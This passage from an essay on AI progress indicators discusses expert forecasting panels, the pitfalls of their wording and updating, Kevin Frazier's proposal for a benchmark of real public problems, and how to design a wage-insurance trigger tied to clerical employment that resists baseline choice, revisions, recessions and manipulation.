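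Other rounds cover outcomes further from the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asks about company valuations and hiring, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The panel also forecasts the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI. Before November 2025, experts expected 4 per cent for 2025, 8 per cent for 2027 and 18 per cent for 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. Manifold's traders lean slightly higher for 2027, giving roughly even odds that the share will exceed 10 per cent.

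Expert forecasts of a slow indicator can change before the indicator itself does. Nobody can observe the 2030 figure yet, but if a panel of experts raised its forecast from 18 to 40 per cent, that change would be visible at once. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a first attempt at this, in which the panel repeated a question from its first round in 2025. But experts read the same benchmark results as everyone else, so someone who updates on a new model's scores, and then again because the panel did, counts the scores twice.

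Wording can also change what a forecast means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 per cent. The institute behind the panel first presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then changed the text after critics objected. An expected share of votes is different from a probability. If every expert were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 25 per cent even though no one was uncertain about the result.

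Records so far suggest that most forecasters underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. These results mostly concern what AI can do, so they are weak grounds for raising a panel's forecasts of growth or employment, which also depend on diffusion and for which company leaders have no comparable record.

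### Setting real problems as the test

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a counterpart made up of public problems. AI might have to design three new antibiotics that work against resistant bacteria within a year, warn of flash floods six hours ahead with 90 per cent accuracy, or write study plans that raise students' results by two grade levels. A consortium of universities, charities, specialists and civil society groups would choose the goals and keep updating them. Frazier wants laboratories to compete for these prizes as hard as they do on leaderboards, and wants the public to hear about AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

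Some of the goals are really benchmarks, and their usefulness depends on the details. One is for AI to detect early eye disease, with more than 95 per cent accuracy, from scans of people with diabetes. If 4 per cent of the people screened have the disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 96 per cent accurate but detects no cases. The test would need separate targets for the share of sick people the program detects and the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. The goal for study plans is much closer to an outcome, and the tutor trials show how much would depend on whether students used the plans.

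Frazier accepts that developers will optimise for any test, but argues that complicated real problems with several criteria are harder to game. This is plausible for antibiotics, since a compound that kills resistant bacteria is useful whatever the developer's motive. It is less convincing for the qualitative expert reviews he also suggests, particularly as he would let AI companies help pay for the exam.

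### Designing a milestone that people can use

Suppose a government wants to offer wage insurance once AI displaces large numbers of clerks. Wage insurance covers part of the difference in pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. A minister might first propose starting payments when AI has cut clerical employment by 10 per cent.

The draft doesn't give a baseline. If the country has a million clerks and their number was already falling by 2 per cent a year, it will be about 904,000 after five years, a drop of nearly 10 per cent even without AI. The government should publish the expected number for each future year now, along with the exact list of occupations. The milestone for the fifth year would be 10 per cent below 904,000, or about 814,000. If officials chose the baseline later, they could pick whichever year gave the result they wanted.

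The national statistics office is the obvious choice to publish the figure, provided it already counts clerks for other purposes. The ministry that would pay has an interest in a high number, and employers' accounts of why they cut jobs are unreliable. AI companies' safety thresholds are weaker on this point because the companies calculate most of the figures themselves.

Statisticians revise their estimates, so the rule should specify which estimate counts. Suppose the first estimate shows a shortfall of 10.3 per cent and the second shows 9.7. The law could use the second estimate for two quarters in a row and ignore later revisions. The growth bet between economists and AI forecasters similarly specifies which estimate decides close cases.

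Employment milestones need a rule for recessions. If a slump leaves clerical employment 11 per cent below its baseline and other employment 6 per cent below, only 5 points of the fall are specific to clerks, and subtracting the general fall would stop the milestone from being met. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (2025) describes a wager on whether American unemployment would stay below 8 per cent in 2027. Manheim bet that it would not, partly because of AI and partly because a recession looked more likely. If he wins, the result alone won't show which reason was right. A drawback of the subtraction is that AI that displaced workers in every occupation at once would look like a recession.

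Employment also reacts late. In the French data, permanent hiring in exposed jobs fell by more than a quarter while headcount hardly changed, so a shortfall of 10 per cent could take many years to build up. Indicators with different lags can trigger different actions:

| Indicator | Typical lag | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical job advertisements, relative to others | weeks | 25% below baseline for six months | Set up the payment system and offer training |
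| Clerical employment, relative to other jobs | months to years | 10% below baseline for two quarters | Start wage insurance |
| Workers' share of national income | years | 5 points below its 2026 level for two years | Parliament reviews taxes and benefits |

The labour share would eventually show the effect if AI affected every occupation. Advertisements are noisy, so they trigger only cheap, reversible steps. Requiring all three indicators to move before acting would reduce false alarms but be far too slow. Starting payments when any one of them moved would repeat the weakness of deBoer's list.

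The strongest objection is that a policy trigger invites manipulation. Once a statistic determines whether money is released, employers, unions and ministers all have more reason to distort it. A firm could rename its clerks "customer coordinators" to move them off the list, and a government short of cash could press the statistics office to change its definitions.

Payments that rise gradually with the measured shortfall reduce the gain from small distortions. If wage insurance costs $1 billion a year and starts in full at a shortfall of 10 per cent, moving the figure from 9.9 to 10 is worth $1 billion. If payments instead rise steadily between shortfalls of 5 and 15 per cent, the same change is worth $10 million. Tax records also help, because a firm that misreports its staff in them risks a penalty. An expert panel like the one Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025 could overrule obvious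 relabelling, but the parties would fight over who sits on it.
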